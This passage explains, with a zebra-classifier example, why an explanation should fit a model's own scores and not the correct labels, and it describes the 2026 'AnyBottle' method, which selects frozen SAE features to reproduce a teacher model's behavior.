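| horse on bare ground | 45 | 0 | horse | horse |

A search for concepts that predict the correct labels will choose "stripes", which is right every time. "Grass" is right only 90 percent of the time and adds nothing once stripes are known. But the classifier labels an image "zebra" exactly when it contains grass. A new classifier based on stripes would be excellent, but stripes would be the wrong explanation for the existing classifier's answers, including its ten mistakes.

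If the search used the classifier's own answers rather than the correct labels, it would select "grass". This is closer to what the classifier uses, but it misses the effect of stripes on the score. Fitting the classifier's scores instead recovers both weights, because the photographs include every combination of stripes and grass.

*AnyBottle* (2026) starts with features discovered by a frozen SAE and keeps only those needed to reproduce the behavior of another model, called the teacher. Because it fits the teacher's behavior instead of the correct labels, a shortcut the teacher uses can stay in the explanation even when it leads to mistakes. But like any surrogate, the method can't separate concepts that always occur together in the photographs.
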